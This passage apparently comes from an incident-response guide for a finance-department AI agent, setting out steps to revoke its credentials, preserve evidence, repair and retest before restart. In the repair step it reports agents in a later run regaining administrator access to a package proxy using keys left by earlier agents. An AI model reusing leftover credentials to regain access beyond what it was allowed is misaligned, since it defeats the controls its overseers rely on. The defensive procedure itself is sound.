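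2. **Revoke its credentials.** Administrators disable the agent's account in the finance system and the harness's credentials for the gateway and the model provider. Employees' accounts keep working. The finance department holds every unpaid draft from the agent, because revoking a credential doesn't cancel the drafts already made with it.

3. **Preserve the evidence.** The security team copies the working folder first, because it is held in memory and will disappear if the server restarts. It then saves the conversation, the scripts, the five kinds of record and the exact versions of the software and rules. The copies go to storage that neither the agent nor its administrators can change.

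4. **Repair it.** The team finds the cause before it changes anything, and asks whether earlier alerts had the same cause. If the agent's code may have reached the harness or the gateway, the team rebuilds that machine from a clean copy and replaces every key it held. At OpenAI, agents in a later run regained administrator access to the package proxy with key material that earlier agents had left in its storage. The company also tells any supplier whose prices or bank details may have leaked, since the supplier may have no other way to find out.

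5. **Retest it.** The team repeats the full set of tests and adds a harmless version of whatever went wrong. A named manager who did not make the repair then approves the restart. If nobody can explain how the incident happened, the agent stays off and the clerks process the invoices by hand.

The company should rehearse the first two steps on its test copy, with a script running and a draft in progress, and time them from the first alert to the last refused call.
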